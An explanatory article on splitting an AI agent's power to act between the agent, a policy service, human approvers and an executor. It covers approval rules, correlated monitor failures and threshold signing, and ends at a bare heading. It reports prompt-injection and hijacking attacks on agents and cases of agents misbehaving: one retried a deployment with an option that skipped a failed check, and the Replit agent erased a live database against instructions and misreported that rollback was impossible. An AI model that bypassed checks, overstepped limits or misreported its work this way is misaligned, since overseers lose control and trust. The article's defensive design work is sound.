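# Splitting the power to act between an AI agent and independent approvers

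## What it means to split the power to act

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools, for example to send a payment, run a command or delete a file. Splitting the power to act means building the system around the agent so that the agent can propose a consequential action but cannot carry it out alone. An action here is a change the agent proposes to make outside its own conversation. It first needs the consent of one or more approvers, which may be people, programs outside the agent, or both. The arrangement is much older than AI. Banks, armies and computer designers developed versions of it to restrain people, under the name separation of duties, which is the rule that no single party may carry out every step of a sensitive operation.

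### One invoice, four roles

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. An invoice for 48,000 euros arrives from a firm the company has used for years, with a notice that the firm has changed banks. The agent matches the invoice to a purchase order, takes the account number from the notice and proposes a transfer to the new account.

Suppliers sometimes change banks, but criminals also commonly send notices of new bank details in business email compromise, a fraud in which they pose as a known business contact to redirect a payment. The invoice alone doesn't show which case this is. The FBI puts reported losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud on its list of internet crimes, and CyberScoop reports that most of that fraud ran through wire transfers.

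The agent has read more about this payment than anyone else: the invoice, the notice, the purchase order and perhaps months of correspondence. It is also the most exposed to manipulation, because outsiders wrote much of what it reads. In a proper split, the agent can fill in the amount, recipient and account number, but it can't send the payment because it doesn't hold the password or key that the bank accepts.

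The proposal goes next to the policy service, software outside the agent that decides whether a proposed action is allowed, refused or sent to a human. It may apply fixed rules or use an AI model of its own. It bases its decision on the proposed transfer, the company's rules and the supplier register. Suppose the rules send a payment to a human if it exceeds 10,000 euros or goes to an account that changed within the last thirty days. This transfer meets both conditions. The policy service cannot start a payment or find out whether the supplier really moved its account.

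A manager in the accounts department can check with the supplier by calling a number from the old contract. That call is the main thing a human adds here. The manager can approve or refuse, but should not be able to do the agent's part as well. Banks already offer this restriction as a setting. RBS (2025) offers business customers a role whose holder may approve most types of payment but never their own. The role also hides account balances, transactions and statements. This limits what a dishonest approver can learn, but it also means that a diligent manager with only that role could not look up which account received last month's payment.

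The last component is the executor, which carries out the action and is the final point at which anyone can stop it. It holds the bank credential and sends the transfer only after checking that the policy service and the manager have both consented to it. It makes no judgment of its own about the supplier. If either consent is missing, broken or unanswered, the executor blocks the transfer, which engineers call failing closed. If the supplier says on the phone that it never changed banks, the manager refuses consent and the money isn't sent. If the supplier confirms the change, the payment goes out an hour late, and this delay is one of the drawbacks of splitting the power to act.

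Few companies would want more than one person to approve every invoice. Bank of Scotland's *Online payment control* lets a business either set a limit for each user, above which a second user must approve the payment, or require two or three users to approve every payment.

### Where the idea comes from

The classic statement in computing is from 1975, in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of its eight principles for designing protection mechanisms, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with the observation in 1973 and note that it was already applied to bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons. Once there are two keys, a designer can keep them apart and make different programs, organisations or individuals responsible for them, so that "no single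 accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects. It matters for the invoice that Saltzer and Schroeder already counted programs among the possible keyholders, and that one mechanism is supposed to cover error, trickery and disloyalty without anyone having to work out which is present.

Requiring two approvals is of little use if an agent can act without them. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore also asked for complete mediation, meaning that the system checks every access to every object. Under their principle of fail-safe defaults, the system should refuse access unless it has been explicitly permitted. They reasoned that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a wrongful refusal, which somebody complains about, while a mistake in one that lists forbidden things tends to let something through, which nobody may notice. A policy service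 that holds a list of approved supplier accounts will therefore fail more visibly than one that holds a list of known fraudulent accounts.

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version into computer security in 1987. Military systems concentrated on keeping secrets, but Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worry about wrongful changes to their records, whether by fraud or by mistake. In their model, people work on important data only through approved programs. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data, and a person who certifies an entry on that list may not run the program it covers. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records a meeting that four professional and government bodies sponsored in October 1987 to discuss the paper. In the invoice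 example, the model forbids letting one agent both edit the supplier register and propose payments from it, even if a separate program checks each payment against the register.

Banks commonly split the power to act through a procedure called maker-checker. Citi's *Why Dual Approval Matters* (2018) describes a maker who creates the payment request and a checker, with the same level of authentication, who reviews and releases it. The checker guards against scams, stolen login details, processing errors such as a mistyped account number, and fraud by employees. Citi also insists on two individuals with distinct logins, since anyone with a shared password could act as both maker and checker. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, treats this "four-eyes principle" as part of ordinary internal control and wants banks to separate the functions of committing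 the bank, paying away its funds and accounting for its assets and liabilities. It also wants staff in control functions to have enough expertise and authority to be an effective check on the people who bring in the business, a condition that software designers tend to forget. A second signature adds little protection if the signer does not understand the payment or does not dare to refuse it.

The launch system for the Minuteman, an American nuclear missile, used physical design to enforce this split. Two officers staffed each underground launch centre. A metal box held the two launch keys, and each officer put a personal padlock on it at the start of a shift so that neither could open it alone, according to the National Park Service's *Missileers*. When an order came, both had to agree that it was authentic before they took out the keys. They then had to turn the keys at the same moment.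 According to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. Even then, no missile could launch until a second "vote" arrived from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

The 12-foot separation physically prevented an officer from acting alone, even one who had decided to ignore the rule.

The designers also worried that a launch centre might block an authorised launch. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article, explains that other launch centres can override one that tries. Any approver can err by consenting to an action it should have refused (a miss) or by refusing a legitimate one (a false denial). A system that needs many consents has fewer misses but more false denials, unless its designers compensate for this.

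The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires more than the presence of two people. Each member of a two-person team must know the task's safety requirements, be able to detect an incorrect act promptly, and take immediate steps to stop it. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. A violation occurs as soon as a lone individual has the opportunity to tamper, even if no tampering takes place. This last standard should also apply to software, so a design that lets an agent send money alone is faulty even if the agent has never done so.

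The missile crew's check was limited to whether the order was authentic. The crew did not judge whether it was wise, and only the President had the authority to give it. Similarly, a manager who confirms that the payment request came from the company's own agent has learned nothing about the supplier's bank account.

### Asking, advising and consenting

People describe three quite different arrangements as "the agent needs approval", and only one of them splits any power.

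A company can instruct an agent to ask before paying more than 10,000 euros, and the agent will often comply. But if the agent holds the bank credential, only its compliance prevents an unapproved payment, and a fault in the agent may affect its compliance too. Saltzer and Schroeder classed such measures as features for preventing mistakes. They noted that many systems of their day had plenty of these but no real protection, and warned against claiming that these features provided any security.

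A company can also have another program review the proposed transfer and report any concerns to the agent, such as that the account is new and the request looks suspicious. This helps because a mistaken agent may well correct itself, but the agent still makes the final decision on its own proposal.

In the remaining arrangement, the executor will not act until it receives the approver's consent. If the agent ignores the approver, misreads the answer or never asks, no transfer happens. We can classify any system by checking whether the money still moves when the agent disregards the approver's answer. If it does, the approver is only an adviser.

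The difference is easy to miss from outside, because all three can put the same "Approve this payment?" box on a manager's screen, and one product can mix them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the controls on Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. One component only gives advice. It scans the material the agent reads and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds something that looks like planted instructions. A separate classifier, an AI model that judges proposed actions, can block an action before it runs. When the agent delegates part of a task to a helper agent, a check on the delegation can deny it, while a check on the helper's results can only attach a warning. Anthropic's log of incidents also includes an agent whose deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent then retried with an option that skipped the check. Because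 the agent could switch that check off, it was only advice, whatever its designers intended.

Auto mode also returns the user to approving actions by hand after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026. But Anthropic lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project directory without the classifier checking, reasoning that users can review such edits later. So the power to act is split for only some actions, as it is in the company that lets small invoices through.

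### How each party can fail

A thief gets the 48,000 euros only if something goes wrong with the proposal and every approver then misses it. How likely that is depends on whether the parties fail independently.

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and each could arise in the accounts department. The first is prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material the agent reads divert it from its user's task. The bank notice, for example, might contain text telling any AI that reads it to treat the new details as verified. The second is an honest mistake. When a user asked one of Anthropic's agents to "cancel my job", it picked the job with the closest matching name and tried to delete it. A payment agent could confuse two suppliers in the same way. The third is overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes beyond what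 the user asked for without hostile intent. If a payment is stuck because the account numbers do not match, the agent might edit the supplier register so that the invoice can go through. This is hard to spot because each step looks like sensible problem-solving. The fourth is misalignment, in which the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic's answer to all four is to block the action, and an approver can refuse the transfer without knowing why the agent requested it. The cause matters more after the refusal, because a mistaken agent will probably accept it, while a prompt-injected or misaligned one may look for another way to move the money.

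The policy service can fail because someone has tampered with it. An intruder who adds the fraudulent account to the approved list gets a valid consent for this payment and every later one. Citi's practice reflects this danger, since it highly recommends dual approval for payments but requires it for changes to users' profiles and entitlements. Perhaps more often, the rules are badly written. A rule that checks only the amount of each transfer will pass five payments of 9,600 euros under a 10,000-euro limit. Rules can also be too broad because users want to save clicks. Anthropic found that many users had set up blanket permissions for this reason, and that these would have kept the commands most capable of causing damage from reaching its classifier. Auto mode now suspends the broad permissions it recognises, but Anthropic concedes that any list of them will be incomplete.

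Human approvers may rubber-stamp requests, approving them by habit without examining the action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission requests they see, and that people stop looking closely after enough of them. The acceptance rate alone does not prove inattention, because most requests may be harmless. Even a careful manager can be deceived, for instance by calling the telephone number printed on the false notice. A manager who is not deceived can still be pressured by a finance director who wants the supplier paid by five o'clock, or by a criminal making threats. The Air Force screens its missile crews for mental, physical and personal fitness partly for this reason, but most accounts departments do not screen their staff this way. Citi recommends at least three eligible approvers for each transaction, so that a holiday or an illness does not hold up payments.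 However, if any one of them can release the money alone, each additional approver gives a fraudster another person to target.

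## How much protection a second approval adds

A second approval protects against an attacker taking control of one of the parties and against honest parties all overlooking the same fraud. The damage from a takeover is easier to work out because the calculation doesn't require probabilities.

### What an attacker gains from each party

Suppose an attacker controls some of the parties in the 48,000-euro transfer. The attacker may gain control through a break-in, a bribe or deception, so an agent that believes a false bank notice counts as controlled for that payment. The other parties do their jobs, so an agent the attacker doesn't control proposes only payments that match genuine invoices.

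| Party under the attacker's control | Send the 48,000 euros to a thief? | Block a genuine payment? | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | Yes | Invoices, correspondence, bank details |
| Policy service | No | Yes | Proposed payments, rules, supplier register |
| Manager | No | Yes | Payment requests awaiting approval |
| Executor | Yes | Yes | Approved payments, bank credential |
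| Agent and policy service | No | Yes | Everything either one sees |
| Agent and manager | Yes | Yes | Everything either one sees |
| Policy service and manager | No | Yes | Everything either one sees |
| Executor and any other party | Yes | Yes | Everything either one sees |

The payment needs all of these parties, so each can hold it up and none is limited to reading. An attacker who stole an outside auditor's view-only login could only read, though the details might make the next false invoice more convincing.

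The agent and the manager can together pay a thief even when the policy service works correctly. The company's rule requires the manager to approve any transfer to a changed account, so the policy service won't block the transfer once the manager approves it. A rule that refused transfers to any account less than thirty days old would stop this one, but it would also make honest suppliers with new accounts wait a month for their money.

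Controlling both the agent and the policy service is not enough to make a transfer of this size, but only because the executor itself requires the manager's consent. If the executor relied on the policy service to determine which payments need human approval, controlling those two would be enough. It is already enough for payments below 10,000 euros, which the company allows without a manager's consent.

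The most important number in such a table is the size of the smallest group that can pay. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri formally define the requirement that no k − 1 users together hold all the permissions for a sensitive task, so an attacker must control at least k users. In the invoice example k is one, because the executor can pay alone. That is tolerable only if the executor is much harder to take over than the agent, which is plausible for a small program that reads no invoices and makes no judgments. Leaving the executor aside, k is two, though a company that counted one proposer and two approvers might have expected three.

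Counting permissions at a single moment can also mislead. Li and colleagues describe a user, Bob, who orders goods, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorise payments. He can now authorise payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, an AI agent could approve its own proposals if a company reassigned it from proposing payments to approving them while those proposals were still waiting. To prevent this, the system has to record who did what on each payment.

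A party that can only veto does less harm than one that can initiate. If an attacker controls the manager alone, invoices go unpaid, suppliers complain, and the company finds another way to pay them. If an attacker controls the executor, the money may be gone before anyone notices. Adding a party with only a veto never creates a new way to pay, unlike adding one that can send money by itself.

Blocking can still do harm. An attacker who can stop every payment can demand a ransom, and an approver who is on holiday can also hold up payments. *Resiliency Policies in Access Control* (Li, Wang and Tripunitara, 2009) defines the opposite requirement, that staff can still complete a task when any s of them are absent. In its example of an office with five employees, three can endorse a release of funds. The office can still release funds with any two people absent, but not if all three endorsers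 are away.

This requirement can conflict with separation of duties. If two people must both approve a payment, the absence of either one stops it. The same conflict appears when several parties share a cryptographic key. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019) points out that in a scheme that needs all three shares, two dishonest holders cannot learn the key, but one can prevent every signature.

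### When both approvers miss

Honest approvers make mistakes too. Suppose a fraudulent transfer reaches two approvers, and let m1 and m2 be their miss rates, the shares of fraudulent payments that each would approve. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is zero if the two err independently and positive if they tend to miss the same frauds. The probability that both miss is

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2)).

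If the approvers' mistakes are independent, the answer is m1·m2. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, which adjusts for shared mistakes.

Suppose one approver misses 10% of frauds and the other misses 20%. If their misses are independent, 2% of frauds get past both. Counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4, so a correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Then 8% of frauds get past both, which is only slightly better than the stronger approver's 10% alone. Out of 1,000 frauds, the stronger approver misses 100. An independent second approver would catch 80 of those, but the correlated one catches only 20.

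With these miss rates, r cannot exceed about 0.67. At that value, the weaker approver misses every fraud that the stronger one misses, and the second approval adds nothing. A negative correlation would be better than independence, because each approver would tend to catch what the other misses.

Measurements on real checks cover much of this range. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several automated checks on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of the actions and an AI judge missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% both missed the same 5.2%, compared with an expected 1.1%. By the formula, the two judges had a correlation of about 0.43. The result for the rules is less certain because it rests on only seven joint misses. Yang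 detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish independence.

Yang also converts a joint miss rate into an equivalent number of independent checks, by dividing its logarithm by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the checks' miss rates. In the illustration, the joint rate of 8% makes two approvers worth about 1.3 independent ones. If the approvers' misses overlapped completely, the result would be 1.18 instead of 1, because their miss rates differ. Yang's pairs of AI judges were worth between 1.2 and 1.6 independent checks, and the rules paired with one judge were worth between 1.8 and 2.1.

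An approver's miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds to other checks. When Yang extended the fixed rules, their miss rate fell from 13.4% to 10%, but at least one judge in any group of three was already catching each of the newly caught actions.

Low correlation between the approvers doesn't help much if the added approver catches little. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 dangerous commands, adding human reviewers to the AI classifier would have reduced the number missed only from 116 to 110.

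These calculations also depend on what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if sending an action to a human counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it did not. The policy service in the invoice example also sends actions to a human when it refers transfers to the manager. If a company counts the referral of a fraudulent transfer as a catch, and then multiplies the policy service's miss rate by the manager's, it counts the manager's work twice.

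### The price in refused payments

A fraud gets past two required approvers only if both miss it, but either of them can refuse a genuine payment. Suppose each wrongly refuses 5% of genuine payments. If their errors are independent, a genuine payment passes both with probability 0.95 × 0.95, so the company wrongly refuses 9.75% of them, almost twice the rate with one approver.

Correlation between the approvers' errors lowers the false-denial rate, because two approvers who wrongly refuse the same payment cause one delay instead of two. At r = 0.5 the rate is about 7.4%. Two approvers who think alike give less protection but delay fewer legitimate payments, so staff may prefer them.

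Whether a second approval is worthwhile depends heavily on how rare fraud is. Suppose ten of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, each worth 48,000 euros. One approver who misses 10% of frauds lets one through on average, losing 48,000 euros. Adding a second, independent approver with the same miss rate reduces the expected loss to 4,800 euros but adds about 475 wrongly refused payments. The second approval is worthwhile if sorting out each of these refusals costs less than about 91 euros, before counting the time spent on the other reviews. A phone call to a supplier probably costs less than that, but a missed delivery could easily cost more.

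### Two approvals out of three

A company can recover most of the lost payments by asking three approvers and requiring any two to agree. The illustrative figures below assume that each approver independently misses 10% of frauds and wrongly refuses 5% of genuine payments. The last two columns show how many approvers an attacker must control to force a payment through or to block one.

| Consents required | Frauds approved | Genuine payments refused | Needed to force | Needed to block |
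|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Two of two | 1% | 9.75% | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 3 | 1 |
| One of three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 1 | 3 |

Under the two-of-three rule, a fraud succeeds if exactly two approvers miss it (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%), for a total of 2.8%. A genuine payment fails only if at least two approvers refuse it. The company approves nearly three times as many frauds as it would under two of two, but refuses less than a tenth as many genuine payments. In general, if any k of n approvers can release a payment, an attacker needs k of them to force it through and n − k + 1 to block it. Two of three is the smallest arrangement in which one bad approver can neither force a payment through nor block one.

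If the first two approvers agree, their answer decides the outcome, so the company can call the third only when they disagree. With these rates, they disagree on 9.5% of genuine payments and 18% of frauds.

A company might let any one of three approvers release a payment, to cover holidays. If an attacker can ask each of them in turn, this raises the share of frauds approved from 10% to 27.1%.

Shared mistakes narrow the gap between these rules. Suppose the three approvers reach the same verdict for a common reason on half of all payments and judge independently on the other half, with each approver's overall error rate unchanged. A two-of-two rule now lets through 5.5% of frauds, two-of-three 6.4%, and three-of-three just over 5%, so adding a third mandatory approver to two correlated ones hardly reduces the misses.

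Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested approval rules on a simulated agent that pays suppliers. Each AI monitor compared a proposed payment with one record: the invoice email, the company's vendor record or the supplier's own portal. With monitors running on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, requiring two of three approvals let through no fraudulent payments and blocked no correct ones. Requiring every monitor to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because an attacker who falsified one record caused the monitor checking it to find a mismatch. Most of the test payments were under attack, so the 31% figure does not predict the rate in ordinary use. Zanolini also prepared the attacks against smaller models, so the two-of-three rule may make errors when attacks are designed for the models tested.

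A pool of twelve smaller monitors, four for each record, did worse under simple vote counting. Planted notes led many of them at once to refuse correct payments. The best rule that counted or weighted votes refused 7.4% of correct payments, while a rule that required consent from monitors of at least two different records refused 0.9%. Both rules approved about 0.1% of frauds. The k-of-n formula treats approvers as interchangeable, but these monitors were not.

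### Attackers who try again or choose their case

The 2% and 8% in the earlier illustration apply to a single attempt at an average fraud, but a real attacker can often send another invoice. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, in ten attempts and 87% in a hundred. At 8% per attempt, the chance is 57% in ten attempts.

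Attempts are rarely independent in practice. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same proposal, so resubmitting the proposal gains nothing, although an attacker can learn from each refusal what the limit is. An AI reviewer may answer differently on a second try. A manager who has just refused one odd payment will probably look harder at the next.

An early experiment on agents shows how repeated attempts work when cases differ. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planted instructions for five harmful tasks in material that an agent would read. The agent ran on a Claude model from October 2024. The average success rate was 57% for one attempt and 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had carried the same independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would have been almost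 certain. Repetition evidently helped much more on some tasks than on others, so the average did not describe either group well.

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which kind of fraud to attempt than by repeating the same attempt. Suppose there are a hundred equally common kinds of fraud. The policy service always misses ten, the manager always misses twenty, and two kinds fool both. On average, the policy service misses 10% of frauds, the manager misses 20%, and both miss 2%, the same as if their errors were independent. But an attacker who discovers one of the two kinds that fool both will succeed every time.

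Real averages hide such differences. Yang's fixed rules had an overall miss rate of 13.4%, but the rate was about 6% on two collections of test actions and 53% on a third, which covered cloud systems and other areas the rules did not target. No attacker had chosen those cases. Yang therefore warns against relying on two checks that look independent on average to stop an attacker who targets the actions both miss.

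Zietsman (2026) found a starker split in a small experiment on AI code review. Four AI models each reviewed five faulty programs five times. All four found an electricity-billing error in every run. None found a violation of a medical-coding rule in any run, so adding reviewers from that panel or repeating the reviews would not have helped. Zietsman planted the faults to test this idea, so the experiment shows that shared blind spots exist but not how common they are.

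Attackers who study their target can find blind spots deliberately. When CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute to tailor attacks to the Claude model, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%, measured on user tasks that the team had not used in developing the attacks. That model is now old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. In a later public competition with more than 250,000 attempts, which CAISI helped analyse, attackers succeeded at least once against each of 13 leading models. These results are for hijacking agents, so they indicate how often a bad proposal might reach the approvers, but not how often they would approve it.

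Zanolini tested approval rules against a simulated attacker that could pick whichever prepared attack worked best against each rule. Letting the attacker choose raised the share of correct payments refused from 7.4% to 60% under the best vote-counting rule, and from 0.9% to 10% under the rule that required two different records. Neither rule approved a fraud in this test, so the attacker could block more correct payments but could not steal any.

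The average means little unless attempts are limited. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who gets three tries, as under Claude Code's limit on consecutive blocks, has a 5.9% chance of succeeding at least once. But an attacker can easily get around a limit that applies to each session or invoice, so the company has to count attempts across all invoices that might come from the same fraudster, including those under a new supplier's name.

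## Keeping execution out of the agent's hands

None of these calculations apply if the agent can send the money without asking anyone. In July 2025 an AI agent on Replit, a service for building software, erased a customer's live database during a code freeze, even though the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing. According to *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, the freeze was only an instruction, and the agent's credential gave it access to both the live and test databases. The remedy is to withhold the credential from the agent and let it only request actions.

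### Request, decide, execute

The agent first submits a typed request, which is a record with fixed fields instead of free text or a command. For the invoice, the fields might be the operation ("pay supplier"), the supplier's number, the invoice number, the amount, the currency and the destination account. The policy service can then compare the amount with a limit and the account with the supplier register without interpreting a sentence. Fixed fields also give the agent fewer ways to disguise what it is asking for, although the values can still be false.

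The policy service then decides whether the request can proceed. UT Austin's slides separate four questions about any request: whether the program can read the fields, whether the named objects exist, whether this agent may ask for this, and whether a human has accepted exactly this request. The 48,000-euro request is correctly filled in, names a real supplier and invoice, and comes from an agent that may propose payments. But the manager has not approved it, so the policy service refers it to the manager.

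Once both consents exist, the executor confirms that they are genuine and apply to this transfer. It then uses the bank credential and records the bank's reply. The slides recommend checking that record against the outside world, because the agent's report is not evidence. For example, the Replit agent reported that a rollback was impossible, but a restore then worked.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, runs a version of this design. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent writes structured requests, such as to open an issue or propose a code change, and separate jobs with their own permissions carry out the permitted ones. The agent's job can only read, and the writing jobs start after it has finished, so GitHub says even a fully compromised agent cannot write to the project directly. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that GitHub chose this design because everything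 in one of its automated workflows shares a single trust domain by default, where a rogue agent could read login secrets and contact any server.

Moving the credential out of the agent's hands gives only partial protection. An executor that carries out every well-formed request gives a hijacked agent almost as much power as the credential would. GitHub, for example, lets a project publish or merge the requested changes automatically, and whether anyone reviews them depends on the project's settings.

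### What the split depends on

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, checks have to cover every way the agent could pay. The policy guarantee in *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, fails if the agent can call the signing function directly. In an accounts department, the agent might bypass the checks by using a saved login for the bank's website, a payment button inside the accounting software or a company card number in an old email.

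Designers can't easily be sure they have found every route by which an agent can act, so Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from Cloudflare, puts checks at two boundaries. The software that handles the agent's tool calls checks each one, and network controls restrict which destinations the agent can reach. In Silverlock's example, an agent reconciling a company's ledgers reads a planted note with instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The tool-call check rejects the support request. If the agent tries to connect to the same destination directly, the network controls block the connection. Both checks rely on the same policy, so an error in that policy can defeat both.

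The agent must also be unable to change the rules or the records. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the rules, the users' keys and the secrets on a gateway separate from the agent's machine. The gateway logs each decision before the action takes effect, so the record survives a crash halfway through a payment. The supplier register needs the same protection, because the policy service relies on it.

A missing answer has to count as a refusal. If the manager is at lunch, the log is full or the policy service has crashed, the payment waits. According to UT Austin's slides, programmers should never treat an unavailable operator as implied permission, and a blocked action should return the reason and a new proposal for someone to review. Staff who get only an error message may look for a way around the check.

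### Credentials for a single action

In the simplest design, the executor keeps one permanent bank credential. Anyone who copies it can make payments from anywhere until the company notices. Thieves already collect such credentials in bulk. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, used AI tools already installed on developers' machines to search for credentials, and harvested 2,349 of them from 1,079 machines. The paper also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to outside services, which found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens.

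The alternative is to create a credential for each approved action and let it expire almost at once. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built such a system and give a sample rule for sending money:

1. The agent proposes the transfer and states its purpose, which must be paying a bill or sending a payment.
2. A policy engine checks the agent's trust score, which falls each time the agent makes a suspicious request. It also checks that the agent already holds permission to look up the balance, and that the recipient appears in a source the company trusts.
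3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that permits one transfer within 30 seconds.
4. A separate gateway verifies the signature, the expiry time, the agent's identity and the remaining uses, and confirms that nobody has revoked the token. Then it forwards the call.

The recipient check would stop a payment based on the false bank notice, because the new account number appears only in an outside message. It would also stop a payment to an honest supplier that had changed banks, so a company would need to send such cases to a person. The token names the type of action and the resource, but not the amount or the recipient. The design therefore relies on the program that requests the token to pass on the same payment that the engine checked. This is a weakness in binding, which means tying an approval to the exact content of one action.

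Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a test suite with 949 attempts to hijack an agent. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% when the agent ran on GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero on GPT-5.4. When nobody attacked, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points on GPT-4o and 7.2 on GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only changed what the agent wrote, which no check on tool calls can catch. Others used a field the rules did not protect or a source they had not marked as untrusted. Each figure comes from a single run, and no attacker adapted to the defence, so the zero on GPT-5.4 shows only that existing attacks failed.

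Other designs make a stolen credential less useful. Silverlock ties each token to a second key that the AI model never receives, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) covers agents that manage cloud systems. Its broker creates a short-lived identity for each approved change, unless someone has revoked the approval. It also reserves a one-time number before making the change and rejects any later request with the same number.

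Whoever issues the tokens still has a lot of power, because an intruder who takes over the policy engine can sign a token for any transfer. In *CapSeal* (2026), a single broker issues the permissions, guards the secrets and enforces the limits. This makes it easier to keep the secrets from the agent, but one fault in the broker can compromise both the decision and the execution.

Ganesan's design adds a manager's signature for high-risk actions. The manager receives a summary of the exact action and signs it with a passkey, the kind of key people already use to log in without a password. The service receiving the request checks the signature itself, so an intruder in the policy service cannot forge the manager's consent. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation, and an ordinary bank would have to agree to check such signatures.

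### Splitting the signing key

With a threshold signature, no party holds the complete credential, not even the executor. Suppose the bank accepts a transfer only if it carries a digital signature made with a particular private key. In a k-of-n scheme, the company splits that key into n shares, each with its own holder, and signing requires any k of the n holders.

The usual method, Shamir secret sharing, hides the key in a polynomial of degree k − 1. For two of three, the polynomial is a straight line. Take a toy key of 7 and the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The agent receives f(1) = 12, the policy service f(2) = 17 and the manager f(3) = 22. Infinitely many lines pass through any one of these points, so a single share does not reveal the key. Two points fix the line, and any pair of holders can work back to f(0):

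- Agent and policy service: 2 × 12 − 17 = 7
- Agent and manager: (3 × 12 − 22) / 2 = 7
- Policy service and manager: 3 × 17 − 2 × 22 = 7

Real schemes use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so a single share is equally compatible with every possible key.

Whoever computed this sum would know the key. Threshold signing lets the holders sign without anyone assembling the key. A Schnorr signature, a common type, contains a number z = r + c·s, where s is the key, r is a one-time random number and c is a hash that depends on the message. Because the formula only multiplies s by c and adds the result to r, the agent can contribute 2 × 12 × c and the policy service −17 × c, each plus its own random part of r, and the contributions add up to z.

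*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a safe way for the holders of a split key to sign together. The signers first commit to their random numbers, then send their contributions to a coordinator, which adds them up. The result passes the same verification as a signature from a single signer. The coordinator needs no secret, so the executor can take that role, and an intruder in the executor could delay a payment but not make one. Splitting the key so that any two of three holders can sign raises the smallest group that can make a payment to two members, from one when the executor held the bank credential.

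Any two of the three holders, however, can act without the remaining one.

| Who signs | Who is left out | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and policy service | Manager | A payment that no human has approved |
| Agent and manager | Policy service | A payment that the company's rules forbid |
| Policy service and manager | Agent | A payment that the agent never proposed |

For the invoice, the agent and manager are the most worrying pair, because one false bank notice can mislead both. Their two shares are then enough to approve the payment, even if the policy service's rules forbid it. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes the trade-off between making the policy service's signature mandatory, which enforces the rules but requires the service to stay online, and making it optional, which means the service is only advisory.

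The company could program the policy service to withhold its share from any payment over 10,000 euros until the manager has signed. As long as nobody has tampered with the policy service, this would prevent it and the agent from making such a payment without the manager. The agent and the manager could still make one without the policy service.

Requiring all three shares prevents every bypass in the table, but it lets any one party block payments. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* therefore gives two of three as an example of balancing security against availability. For paying invoices, it may be better to give the agent no share at all. The agent reads the most hostile material, and if any two of the three shares are enough, an attacker who hijacks it already has one of the two needed. If only the policy service and the manager hold shares and both must sign, a hijacked agent can only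 propose payments. However, those two could pay without any proposal, and the manager's absence would stop payments unless a deputy could sign.

A share adds protection only if its holder checks what it signs. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages". The company must also create the shares safely. A single dealer who generates the key and hands out the shares has seen the whole key, so the holders may prefer to generate the key jointly.

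### An experiment with 313 cases

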